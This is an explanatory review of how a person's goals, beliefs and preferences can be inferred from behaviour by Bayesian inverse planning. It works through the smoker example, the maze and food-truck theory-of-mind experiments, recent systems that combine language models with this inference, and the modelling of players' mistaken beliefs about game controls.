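# Inferring People's Goals When They Plan with Limited Knowledge and Inconsistent Time Preferences

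## How a goal can be read from behaviour

Preference inference means working out what people value from the choices they make. Economists have long studied it, psychologists study how ordinary people do it when they watch one another, and social networks do a version of it when they use past clicks to pick the next post. The usual approach assumes that a person wants certain things, plans roughly how to get them, and acts on that plan. Given a model of how people plan, a program can work backwards from their actions to what they want.

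Whether the inferred goal is correct then depends on whether that model describes how people really choose. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A program with a month of records can forecast his behaviour very well, since he will almost certainly smoke tomorrow. But if the program also assumes that people mostly do what they value most, it will wrongly infer that he prefers smoking to not smoking. Its forecasts will still be accurate, so they won't reveal the mistake.

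### From wants to actions

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome or action to show how much a person values it. Machine-learning papers usually call it a reward function. Predicting behaviour from these numbers also requires a description of the situation, typically a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the utility of each action in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action.

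*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) illustrates the idea with golf. The state consists of the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot. The transition probabilities describe where the ball might land, which is less certain for difficult shots. Each stroke has a reward of −1.

A good shot is often one that sets up the next, so a planner has to look past the immediate result. The expected utility of an action adds up what it brings now and what will follow on average:

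EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + average of EU(s′, a′)

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and a′ the next action. The definition is recursive because the value of an action depends on what the person expects to do next. For now, we assume that people predict their own later actions correctly.

A perfect planner always takes the action with the highest expected utility. As a model of people this breaks at once: a single wrong turn would have probability zero under every goal that makes it a wrong turn, and one slip would rule out the person's true goal for good. Most models therefore use softmax choice, also called Boltzmann-rational choice:

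P(a | s) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a))

The model of the person is the whole rule that turns his utilities, beliefs and limits into actions. Its simplest common form is softmax over correctly computed expected utilities, which makes better actions more likely but leaves worse ones possible. The number α sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At α = 0 he chooses at random, and as α grows he comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest expected utility.

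### Running the plan backwards

Bayes' rule turns the model around:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the person act. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that someone with this goal would act as this person did, which comes from the model of the person. Multiplying the two, then scaling so that the probabilities of all the goals sum to 1, gives the posterior. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, described this procedure as "inverse planning", by analogy with the idea that vision is inverse graphics, in which the brain recovers a scene from the image the eye receives. In machine learning, the same kind of problem is called inverse reinforcement learning.

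A small case shows the arithmetic. A walker stands at a fork. Going left leads to goal A in 2 steps and to goal B in 4. Going right leads to B in 2 steps and to A in 4. Each step costs 1, and after the fork the walker goes straight on. If he wants A, then left has an expected utility of −2 and right has −4. With α = 1, the probability that he goes left is

exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−4)) = 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.018) = 0.88

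If he wants B, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.12 that he goes left. An observer who starts with even odds and sees him go left now gives A a probability of 0.88. This choice multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 7.4. If his choice at a second fork is equally strong evidence for A, the odds rise to about 55 to 1 and the probability to 0.98.

How strongly a step counts as evidence depends on α. With α = 0.5, wrong turns are more likely under the model, so the first step raises the probability of A only to 0.73, and it takes two steps to reach the 0.88 that one step gives with α = 1. The prior also matters. If only one walker in five at this fork wants A, a single left step with α = 1 raises the probability to 0.65.

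The same quantities can also predict the walker's later choices. After one left step, with even prior odds and α = 1, the chance that he again takes the short way to A at a similar fork is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79. The first product covers the case where he wants A, and the second the case where he wants B but goes towards A by mistake.

In this example, the observer infers the walker's goal by comparing the branch taken with the one not taken. If both branches had been equally long for both goals, the choice would have given no evidence about the goal. Infants also seem to take into account what a person could have done instead. In a study by Gergely and colleagues that Baker and colleagues describe, infants watched an adult switch on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands had been free, most of the infants copied the head press a week later. When she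 had been using her hands to wrap herself in a blanket, only a few did, and the others pressed the box by hand. If her hands were free, she presumably had a reason to use her head.

### Do people infer goals this way?

The 2009 paper by Baker and colleagues reported the first full test of inverse planning against human judgements of goals. Two earlier papers reported smaller tests. The one with the light-box example had 16 observers predict the routes of a cartoon mouse looking for cheese. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) reported two experiments with the same design as the first two in the 2009 paper, which added a third experiment and a fuller comparison of models.

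In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's subject pool watched a small circle move across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The researchers introduced the circle as a member of an intelligent alien species heading for one of three goals, marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, with a gap in some displays. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. They did this for 99 displays, which differed in the position of C, the wall, the route and how much of the route they saw. Until the circle reached its goal, the models gave it a penalty of 1 for moving straight or standing still and √2 for moving diagonally.

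Baker and colleagues compared four accounts of what the participants were doing. All four used softmax choice over these costs, but they differed in what a goal could be. The simplest assumed one fixed goal for the whole route. The second let the goal change with a small probability at each step. The third allowed a subgoal, a place the circle meant to pass through before its final goal. The last was a rule of thumb that used only the latest move and took the goal to be whatever the circle had just moved towards.

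The predictions of these accounts differed most in the displays with a gap. In some of these, the circle went around the wall although the gap offered a shorter way to B. People lowered their ratings of B early, which makes sense because a circle whose goal was B would have gone through the gap. At the tenth step, the latest moves pointed equally towards A and B, but people still rated A nearly twice as likely. The rule of thumb gave them about equal ratings because it discarded the earlier part of the route. When the circle then turned sharply towards B, people switched to B, but the account with one fixed goal still favoured A because it included all the earlier evidence.

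In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of each route and judged which goal the circle had in mind at a marked earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched one or more complete routes to a single visible goal, then predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each account's predictions and the participants' average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers cross-validated the figures so that an account with an extra parameter would not score higher just by fitting quirks in the data.

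| Account of the goal | Judging the goal during the route | Judging an earlier goal afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The first column is weak evidence for inverse planning, because a rule that looks at one move does almost as well as the best planner. On most of those displays, all four accounts gave similar answers. The other two columns are more informative. People who look back on a route divide it into stretches with different goals, and people who predict a new route look for a stable subgoal. No single account fits participants' answers best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues suggest that people also infer what kind of goal an agent has. They found that in each experiment, the account that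 best matched participants' answers also best explained the routes they saw.

These correlations measure how closely a model's inferences match those of human observers. The researchers designed the routes themselves, so the experiments don't show whether the model or the observers would recover the goals of a real person with ordinary failings. The models also assumed that the circle knew the whole maze. Baker and colleagues note that people may navigate simple spaces nearly optimally, and that the observers' picture of other minds may be simpler than the minds themselves.

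### When the errors all point the same way

In the first maze experiment, the account with one fixed goal matched people best at α = 0.5, while the accounts with changing goals and subgoals did best at 2.0 and 2.5. A single fixed goal can't explain a detour, so that account has to treat the detour as noise. Noise in such a model therefore partly stands for whatever the model leaves out, which bears directly on the smoker. A low α allows for this noise, but each step then gives less evidence about the goal. For the walker at the fork, a single left turn would put the probability of the goal on the left at 0.98 with α = 2, but at only 0.73 with α = 0.5.

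Leaving part of a person's decision-making out of the model is tolerable as long as the omitted part behaves like noise. Softmax assumes that mistakes scatter, so that the best action is still chosen most often over many choices, and that worse mistakes are rarer. With two options and α = 1, a person picks the worse option about 12% of the time if it is worse by 2, about 0.7% of the time if it is worse by 5, and about once in 22,000 choices if it is worse by 10. Evans and colleagues object that human departures from the best action are more systematic than this. They come from beliefs that stay false, poor planning, and biases that push choices in the same direction each time.

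Suppose that, all things considered, a day without cigarettes is worth 1 more to a smoker than a day with them, but he smokes on nine days out of ten. A program gives even odds to two hypotheses, that smoking is better for him by 1 and that not smoking is better by 1. With α = 1, softmax gives the better option a probability of 0.73 and the worse one 0.27. Each day he smokes therefore multiplies the odds that he prefers smoking by 2.7, and each day without cigarettes divides them by 2.7. After ten days, the odds that he prefers smoking are about 3,000 to 1.

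If the program can also estimate the size of the preference, the best fit is that smoking is worth 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) more than not smoking. With that value, softmax predicts that he will smoke on 90% of days. This matches his behaviour exactly, even though the inferred preference has the wrong sign.

Assuming a noisier person delays this mistake but does not prevent it. With α = 0.1, ten days of the same behaviour give odds of only 2.2 to 1, but after a hundred days the odds are back at 3,000 to 1. This is because softmax gives the better of two options a probability of more than one half at any α above zero. If a man values not smoking over smoking by 1, the only α that reproduces his smoking on nine days out of ten is negative, about −2.2. A negative α describes someone who reliably pursues what he likes least, so applying it to his choice of lunch or holiday would get his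 ordinary preferences backwards.

The more a repeated error harms the person, the faster a softmax model leads us to infer that he wants it. If the difference under the two hypotheses is 5 instead of 1, each day he smokes multiplies the odds by about 148.

The subgoal account from the mazes can lead to the same mistake. Baker and colleagues point out that someone who regularly goes a few blocks out of the way at the same spot probably means to, perhaps to buy groceries. That reasoning is good for groceries, but a man who passes the tobacconist every evening and gives in to temptation each time behaves just as regularly, and the method would count that regularity as evidence that he meant to stop there.

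Simulations support the same conclusion as this arithmetic. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested reward inference on simulated people with several common biases, using α fixed at 1, α fitted to the person, and the true model of the bias. Fitting α helped, but a tuned softmax model could not always capture behaviour that was biased in a consistent direction. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming softmax when the error has another structure can badly harm the inference. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if softmax cannot explain what people do even when the researcher knows what they want, it cannot recover what they want from behaviour alone.

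The alternative is to include the error in the model of the person. Suppose the program also considers the hypothesis that the man values not smoking but gives in to temptation on nine days out of ten. This predicts the ten days exactly as well as the hypothesis that he prefers smoking by 2.2, so the record doesn't change the relative odds of the two. The program is no longer confidently wrong, but it can't yet determine what he wants. Distinguishing the two hypotheses requires other behaviour, such as throwing away a full packet or taking a longer route home to avoid a tobacconist. Whether any amount of behaviour could distinguish them is the question of identifiability.

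Three kinds of structured error recur in the research. The first is missing or false knowledge. If a person walks to a shop that closed last week, a model that assumes he knew about the closure will infer that he wanted the walk. The second is inconsistent time preference, as when a smoker plans in the morning not to smoke but does so when the temptation is close. The third is limited planning. Someone who looks only a few steps ahead can run into a loss that a longer search would have revealed, and a model that assumes the longer search will infer that they chose the loss.

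## Limited knowledge: the student looking for a food truck

Someone who walks to a closed shop usually thinks it is open. To work out what he wanted there, a program has to account for what he believed when he set off. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) presents a model that infers a person's beliefs and desires together. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean our ability to explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires. The model treats this ability as an application of Bayes' rule.

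Their main example is a hungry graduate student who leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican. They have only two parking spots, and on some days one is empty. From the door the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, where he finds the Lebanese truck. Then he turns back and eats at the Korean truck.

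People who watch this walk tend to conclude that he likes Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least. They also think he set out expecting to find the Mexican truck behind the building. They infer that he wants Mexican food even though that truck isn't on campus. He passed the Korean truck, so he must have hoped for something he liked better, either Lebanese or Mexican food. He then walked away from the Lebanese truck, which leaves the Mexican one.

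### If he had known where the trucks were

The maze models in the previous section assumed that the circle knew the whole maze. A model of that kind would assume that the student knew all along that the Lebanese truck was behind the building.

In an illustrative case, each step lowers the student's utility by 1, and he has reached the Korean truck, where eating is worth 60 to him. The hidden spot is 10 steps further on, and coming back takes another 10. If he knows that the Lebanese truck is there, walking to it makes sense only if eating there is worth more than 70. Coming back without eating makes sense only if it is worth less than 50, so no value explains both choices. The round trip wastes 20 steps whatever he likes, so softmax choice with α = 1 gives it a probability of at most about exp(−20), or 2 in a billion.

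Softmax gives every walk some probability, so the program still returns an answer. It compares utilities that all make the walk very improbable and favours those that make it slightly less improbable. In this example, any value for Lebanese food up to about 65 makes the walk roughly equally likely, so the program can infer only that the student doesn't like Lebanese food much more than Korean. It can infer nothing about Mexican food, because a student who knows that the Mexican truck is absent takes the same route whether he loves Mexican food or hates it. The estimate of that utility therefore stays at its prior value.

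### From what he sees to where he walks

Baker and colleagues used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to represent a student who has to find out where the trucks are. A POMDP adds observations and beliefs to an ordinary MDP. The student's observations give him some information about the state of the world, and his belief assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. He plans from this belief because he has no direct access to the true state.

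In the food-truck story, the student always knows which square of the grid he is on and where the buildings are. He is unsure only about which truck is in which spot.

**Line of sight.** From each square, the program works out the area the student can see in every direction before a wall blocks his view. He normally notices any truck in that area. The model includes a small probability that he misses something in view, and setting this probability to 0.1 gave the best match to human judgements.

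**Belief update.** After each observation the student revises his belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in y ∝ P(observation | his position, y) × old belief in y

Here y is one possible arrangement of the trucks. Once the student has seen the Korean truck in the near spot, three arrangements remain, because the far spot can hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. Suppose he gives these probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If he rounds the building and sees the Lebanese truck, his belief in the first arrangement becomes 1, because this observation has probability 0.9 under that arrangement and 0 under the other two. If he looks but fails to notice anything, his beliefs don't change, because that observation is equally likely under all three.

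**Planning.** Each action subtracts 1 from the student's utility, and eating at a truck adds the value he places on that truck and ends the episode. The expected utility of a step accounts for how he can use what he learns from it. Walking round the building can be worth the effort because he can stay if he finds the right truck and come back if he doesn't. The model therefore produces exploration without a separate goal of gathering information. Exact planning is intractable for POMDPs in general, so the researchers computed approximate values over a grid of possible beliefs.

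**Choice.** The student chooses by softmax, with expected utilities that now depend on his belief b as well as his position x:

P(a | x, b) ∝ exp(α × EU(x, b, a))

**Inference.** An observer who sees the whole scene, including the truck behind the building, reverses this process. Each hypothesis combines a utility for each truck with a belief the student might have held at the start. The program considered utilities of −20, 0, 20 and so on up to 100 for each truck, which gives 343 combinations, and a similarly coarse grid of starting beliefs. For every hypothesis it follows the student along his path, updates his belief from what he could see at each square, and multiplies together the probabilities of the steps he took. Bayes' rule then gives the joint posterior:

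P(belief, utilities | walk) ∝ P(walk | belief, utilities) × P(belief, utilities)

The model's prediction for a truck is its average utility under this posterior, and its prediction for the starting belief is the average belief.

### One walk, many explanations

The posterior has to be joint because different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same behavior. In a simplified version of the example, the student is at the Korean truck, and the far spot holds either the Mexican truck or nothing. Eating now is worth 60. If he checks the far spot, he finds the Mexican truck with probability p and gets its value V minus 10 for the 10 steps there. Otherwise he comes back and gets 60 minus 20 for the round trip, or 40.

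EU(check) = p × (V − 10) + (1 − p) × 40

This exceeds 60 when p is greater than 20 / (V − 50). If the Mexican truck is worth 100 to him, checking is the better choice when he believes the probability that the truck is there is above 0.4. If it is worth 80, the probability must be above 0.67. If it is worth 70 or less, checking is never the better choice, even when he is certain the truck is there.

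Now suppose an observer considers two values for the truck and three strengths of belief, with all six pairs equally likely at first. The student sets off round the building. With α = 1, the observer's probabilities become:

| Value of the Mexican truck | Student's probability that it is there | Gain from checking | Observer's probability after he checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.2 | −14 | under 0.001 |
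| 80 | 0.5 | −5 | 0.002 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.2 | −10 | under 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.34 |

Three pairs remain, and they are almost equally likely. Checking gains the student 20 under one of them and only 4 under another, but softmax makes him nearly certain to check in both cases, so the walk hardly distinguishes them. The probability that the truck is worth 100 to him has risen only from 0.50 to 0.67.

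The observer's estimate of the student's desire now depends on his estimate of the student's belief. If he learns from another source that the truck is worth 80 to the student, he can be 99% sure that the student put its probability at 0.8. If he learns that it is worth 100, beliefs of 0.5 and 0.8 are equally likely, because a stronger desire can explain the walk even if the student was less confident.

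Baker and colleagues make the same point with Harold, who crosses campus on a Sunday morning and finds the library locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he might have needed the book so badly that he went even though he was almost sure the library was closed. That explanation becomes more plausible if he turns up at midnight on a Saturday, when nobody would expect it to be open. If he is carrying a book that is due the next day, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the night drop box. The time of day and the book in his hand affect how much an observer explains his trip by what he believed and how much by what he wanted.

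The distance to the hidden spot matters too. If the spot is only 3 steps away, the student needs only a 0.14 probability that a truck worth 100 is there to go and check, and 0.26 for a truck worth 80. A short detour is therefore weak evidence that the student strongly wants the truck or strongly believes it is there. In the experiments, people's ratings changed with walking distance as the model predicted.

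In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) imagine a window in the wall that the student can look through but not walk through. If the window is 2 steps from where he stands, looking through it first adds 4 steps. If the Mexican truck is worth 80, looking first is better than eating at once when he thinks the probability that the truck is there is above 0.4, and better than walking straight round the building unless that probability exceeds 0.8. A student who walks round without looking is therefore more confident that the truck is there than one who stops to look.

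An observer can separate the student's beliefs from his desires by watching him when nothing is hidden. Suppose that on another day he can see the Mexican truck 30 steps beyond the Korean one. If Mexican food is worth 100 to him, the walk reduces that to 70, and he goes. If it is worth 80, the walk reduces that to 50, and he eats Korean food, which is worth 60. Once the observer knows the utility of Mexican food to him, the earlier walk becomes evidence about his belief. A program that sees him only on days when the far spot is out of sight can't make this comparison.

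In the second half of the original walk, the student stands beside the Lebanese truck and can eat there at once or go back for Korean food, which is worth 50 after 10 steps. He goes back, so Lebanese food is probably worth less than 50 to him. The food he hoped for when he walked past the Korean truck had to be worth more than 70, which rules out Lebanese food. The posterior therefore shifts to a high utility for Mexican food and an initial belief that the Mexican truck might be there.

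### How closely the model matches people who watch

For the 2011 experiment, the researchers recruited 17 people from MIT's subject pool and excluded one who had not understood the instructions. Participants watched 78 short animations that varied the student's starting point, the shape of the buildings, his path, and whether one or two trucks had come to campus. Shading marked the area he could not see. After each animation, participants rated how much he liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the hidden spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck, or nothing.

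Some animations stopped as soon as the hidden spot came into view. Many participants found these confusing, so the 2011 paper analysed only the 54 in which the student reached a truck and ate. It compared the full model with two simpler versions. In one, the student knows where every truck is. In the other, his initial belief never changes, whatever he sees. When a student turns back, this version only works if he started with a very odd belief.

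The 2017 paper reported a new analysis that compared the model with two other alternatives. One was a version of the model with no penalty for walking. The other was a rule without beliefs or desires, which predicted the ratings from how far the student had moved towards each spot, using ten weights fitted to the participants' answers. The table gives the correlations with the average human ratings.

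| Assumption about the student | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Never updates his belief | 0.61 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Walking costs nothing | – | – | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only | – | – | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The two papers almost certainly analyse the same judgements. Both describe 17 recruits, 6 women and 11 men, with one man left out because he didn't understand the instructions, and the same 78 animations. The later analysis brought back the incomplete walks and dropped five other animations, which left 73. The similar results show that the fit doesn't depend much on which animations the researchers kept, but they aren't a replication with new people.

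The full-knowledge version matches participants' judgments about the student's desires moderately well because people often walk towards what they want. It fails to match their judgments about his beliefs because it can only attribute correct beliefs to him, and participants also attributed false ones.

The rule based on movement does about as well as the full model on beliefs, so the figure of 0.78 by itself is weak evidence that people reason about planning. But the rule does worst of all on desires, and Baker and colleagues point out that its predictions mostly fall into two clusters, with little variation within each. The full model predicts both kinds of rating from one account of the student, with a single fitted value of α.

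The 73 animations behind the figure of 0.91 for desires also vary less than their number suggests. They fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck, or checking the far spot and coming back. Ratings of desire differed between the types but barely within them. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual animations had almost no correlation with the ratings of desire (0.07). For beliefs a modest correlation remained (0.28), because people did adjust those ratings to small differences in the layout. The evidence on desires therefore shows that the model matches people's ratings for about seven types of animation.

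A second experiment in the 2017 paper did use new participants, 176 people recruited online. This time they knew a man's food preferences and had to infer where three food carts were. The man likes Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian. There is one cart in each of three hallways, and the Afghani and Burmese carts may be closed. The participants saw only the man's path and rated how likely each of the six possible arrangements was.

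In one display the student looks into the north hallway, walks on until he can see into the west hallway, and then returns to eat in the north. Participants overwhelmingly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghani cart in the west and the Colombian cart in the east. He doesn't stop in the north at first, so the cart there isn't an open Afghani one. After seeing the west, he gives up on finding anything better without looking in the east, which he would do only if he had found the Afghani cart closed and already knew where the Burmese one was.

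Over 19 such paths, the full model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.91. The version that assumes full knowledge reached 0.63, the rule based on movement 0.61, and the version in which walking takes no effort 0.46. This is better evidence than the first experiment's belief ratings that people use a model of what someone sees and wants, because this time the movement rule matched the ratings much less closely than the full model did. The researchers told participants what the man preferred, so the result doesn't add to the evidence on how people infer preferences. That evidence still comes from the ratings of 16 people.

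### Walks that no belief or desire explains

The five animations that the 2017 paper left out show a limit of this correction. In each, the student starts to the right of a building and walks around its left side to look at the hidden spot, although the right side would have been shorter whatever he believed about the trucks and whatever he wanted to eat. The 2011 paper plotted these walks with the rest, and most of the model's largest errors were on them.

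In the model, the student can be wrong about the trucks, but he knows the layout perfectly and always sees the best route. The model can therefore explain the longer route only as noise. If that route takes 6 extra steps and α = 1, he is about 400 times less likely to choose it than the shorter one. Because this factor is the same under every hypothesis about his tastes, it cancels in Bayes' rule, and the program draws the same conclusions as if he had taken the shorter route.

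The student's route could have other explanations. He may not know about the shorter way, or he may have stopped thinking after finding a route that worked. He may also want something the model leaves out, such as a walk in the sun. Each explanation would require a different addition to the model. Later sections cover people who are wrong about what their actions do and people who plan only part of the way.

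Baker and colleagues reasonably left out the five walks, because they wanted to compare accounts of how people understand sensible behaviour. As a result, 0.91 and 0.78 describe agreement only on walks that some belief and desire can make sensible. A program that learns what real people want will encounter many walks that no belief and desire can make sensible, and it can't exclude them in advance.

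The model also restricts how a belief can be false. Apart from a small chance of missing something in plain view, the student revises his beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires, so he is wrong only about places he hasn't looked. The model doesn't cover a student who forgets that the shop has closed, or who thinks the Mexican truck is likely to be there because he wants it to be. In the second case, a program that starts by assuming that desires and beliefs are independent would count his optimism as a separate reason for the walk and underestimate how much he wants Mexican food.

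Like the maze studies, these experiments measure agreement with human observers. The ratings can't be checked against the student's true favourite truck, because the student doesn't have one. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, the doctoral thesis that includes the food-truck study, Baker (2012) says explicitly that the framework assumes observers expect people to plan rationally, not that people always do. It also assumes that observers explain behaviour by finding the beliefs and desires that make it look most reasonable.

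That difference matters to anyone who wants to know what another person really values. Baker and colleagues suggest that the model's inferences may be true as well as human-like for simple walks to get food, but that observers may also expect good planning in settings where people plan badly. In those settings, the model would still match the observers, but both would be wrong about the person. An observer who expects sensible behaviour could explain the previous section's smoker by looking for a belief that makes smoking reasonable, perhaps that cigarettes are harmless. If the man knows the risks and smokes because he gives in to temptation, the observer has avoided a mistake about his desires by making one about his beliefs.

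Baker and Tenenbaum presented the approach to a more practical audience in a chapter of *Plan, Activity and Intent Recognition* (2014), which Evans and colleagues cite. The book is about software that infers what people are doing and why, for uses such as personal assistants, smart homes and network security. The chapter connects the psychology of the food-truck studies to this field, where success depends on being right about the user, so matching a bystander's judgment is useful only if that judgment is correct.

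### Adding a language model

Applying the food-truck model to a new setting takes a lot of manual work. Someone has to list the possible states, specify what each action does, decide which beliefs and utilities to consider, and run a planner for all of them. Several systems from 2025 use a language model for part of this work and still use Bayes' rule for the inference.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model that can also read images, to turn the written instructions into a small formal model of the world, with its objects and the effects of each action. Gemini also writes down what the person might believe and want, and what he can see. Then it reads the pictures square by square to recover his path. A separate program does the planning and computes the posterior, again assuming softmax choice.

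The researchers tested the system on the original food-truck animations and compared its answers with the participants' published average ratings. The correlations were 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that answered directly from the same pictures and instructions, reached 0.52 and 0.45. When the researchers kept the formal model but asked Gemini to do the inference itself, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.19, so most of the gain comes from the explicit calculation.

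The hand-built model scored 0.78 for beliefs and 0.91 for desires on 73 of the same 78 animations. The comparison is rough, but the automatic version seems less accurate on desires and no less accurate on beliefs. The ratings come from the same 16 people, so this tests the system but adds no new evidence about human observers. Ying and colleagues also had to state rules that a person would take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through a building. In another set of tasks, where a player collects keys to reach a gem, o3 did nearly as well as their system or slightly better on most versions, so the system's advantage varies with the task. Language models have also improved since these comparisons, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how a newer model would do without the separate inference program.

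*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses the language model for more of the steps. The model proposes hypotheses about the person's preferences, reasons about the situation from his point of view, and estimates how likely each available action would be under each hypothesis. The method then combines these estimates with ordinary arithmetic, using Bayes' rule.

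Their first test is a version of the food-truck story with restaurants. A person sees an open Chinese restaurant but keeps walking through the building, passes an open Mexican one, finds the Japanese restaurant closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The sensible conclusion is that he likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. The combined system gave this hypothesis, one of 20, a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o, the language model inside the system, gave it only 1.2% when the researchers asked it for the probabilities directly. When the person instead walked away from an open Japanese restaurant, the combined system gave the same hypothesis 0.3%.

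Gelpí and colleagues collected no human judgements for this task. The system's answers with GPT-4o correlated at 0.94 with those of a hand-written Bayesian model over ten different routes. This shows that the language model can supply usable probabilities for the calculation, but not whether the calculation is right about people, because the Bayesian model makes the same kind of assumptions as the system.

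In another of their tests, unlike in the food-truck studies, the researchers know the person's preferences. Alice is a simulated office worker, played by a second language model, who likes Thai and Indian food among other things. A colleague watches her eat on four occasions, but she gets what she likes only once because illness, location or a short menu limits her choice on the other three. The combined system gave the hypotheses about Thai and Indian food a total probability of 37%, against about 5% for the language model alone. The latter gave 62% to the hypothesis that she prefers plain or comfort food, because it treated meals she had little say in as evidence of her taste. The test illustrates the benefit of the combined system, but with one simulated person and four meals, it is too small to measure that benefit well.

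MMToM-QA is a larger test with known answers, made up of questions about people searching for objects in a simulated apartment. On its questions about goals, Gelpí and colleagues report 67.5% correct for their system with GPT-4, against 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for humans. The improvement is very uneven. The score rose from 2.7% to 80.4% on questions where the person's belief changes during the search, but only from 42.7% to 46.6% where the person has a false belief. An earlier inverse-planning system scored 68.0% on those false-belief questions. The approach is meant to handle false beliefs, so the overall average makes the system look more reliable in its intended use than it is.

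Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, use the language model only to estimate how likely each action is, given a goal and a belief. They train a small model on simulated searches, measure how the training changed its probabilities, and apply the same change to a much larger model without training it. Given video as well as text, their system answered 81.3% of all MMToM-QA questions correctly, including those about beliefs. They describe this as a 4.6% improvement over the best earlier method. Humans scored 93.0%.

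Having a language model supply the action probabilities also changes what the inference assumes about people. Ying and colleagues' system still assumes that the person plans efficiently and chooses by softmax, as in the original food-truck model. Gelpí and colleagues' system instead uses the language model's predictions of what someone would do in a given situation. Those predictions could reflect ordinary human failings that nobody wrote down, but they could also reflect prejudices. Gelpí and colleagues warn that the language model may generate stereotyped hypotheses about a person, which the inference could then entrench.

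## Wrong beliefs about what actions do: the Lunar Lander players

The hungry student knew what each of his steps would do and was unsure only where the trucks were. A person can also see the whole situation but misjudge what his own actions will do. A driver who brakes too late on ice can see the road, the corner and his speedometer, but he misjudges how quickly braking will slow the car. In the terms of a Markov decision process, he is right about the state but plans with the wrong transition probabilities (also called the transition rule).

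A person can correct a false belief about a truck by looking behind the building, but a wrong transition rule is harder to notice because it distorts every plan, even those made when everything is visible. Such errors can also persist despite long experience. People throw things all their lives, yet they tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when predicting how projectiles move. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) starts from the idea that an action that looks like a mistake under the real transition rule can be nearly optimal under the one the person believes.

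In a video game version of the walker example from the first section, the player chooses a branch at each fork by pressing a left or right button. With α = 1, a player who wants A and understands the buttons presses left with probability 0.88, and so does a player who wants B but mistakes each button for the other. If an observer starts with even odds on whether the player wants A or B and on whether the player understands the buttons, the probability of A stays at 0.50 after one left press or after a hundred at similar forks. An observer who assumes the player understands the buttons would put it at 0.88 after one press.

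The observer can resolve this ambiguity by first asking the player to go to A. If the player presses right at two forks in a row, the probability that he is mixing up the buttons rises to 0.98. When he later presses left while pursuing a goal of his own, the observer can assign a probability of 0.87 to B being his goal.

### Fitting the player's own physics

Reddy and colleagues' method first infers what a player believes about the controls from his actions on tasks with known goals. It then uses that belief to interpret his actions when his goal is unknown.

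Ordinary methods for learning physics from data won't do for the first step. A recording contains the state, the button the player pressed and what happened next, but not what he expected to happen next. The program has to infer his expectation from his choice of button. It uses this version of expected utility:

EU(s, a) = average over s′ of [U(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

The average covers the next states s′ that the player expects, weighted by their probabilities under his own rule. The number γ discounts later rewards. V(s′), the value of continuing from s′, is the logarithm of the sum of exp(EU(s′, a′)) over the actions a′ available there. The player then chooses an action by softmax with α = 1.

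The program looks for a transition rule and expected utilities that together make the recorded button presses most probable, with a penalty wherever the expected utilities don't satisfy the equation. Each task has its own expected utilities because the goals differ, but all the tasks share one transition rule.

Several rules may fit the recordings equally well. With a single target, for instance, the program could explain the presses by assuming the player believes that any action will take him to the target next. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several targets, so that one rule has to account for behaviour towards all of them. They also try assuming that the player expects only results that some available action could really produce.

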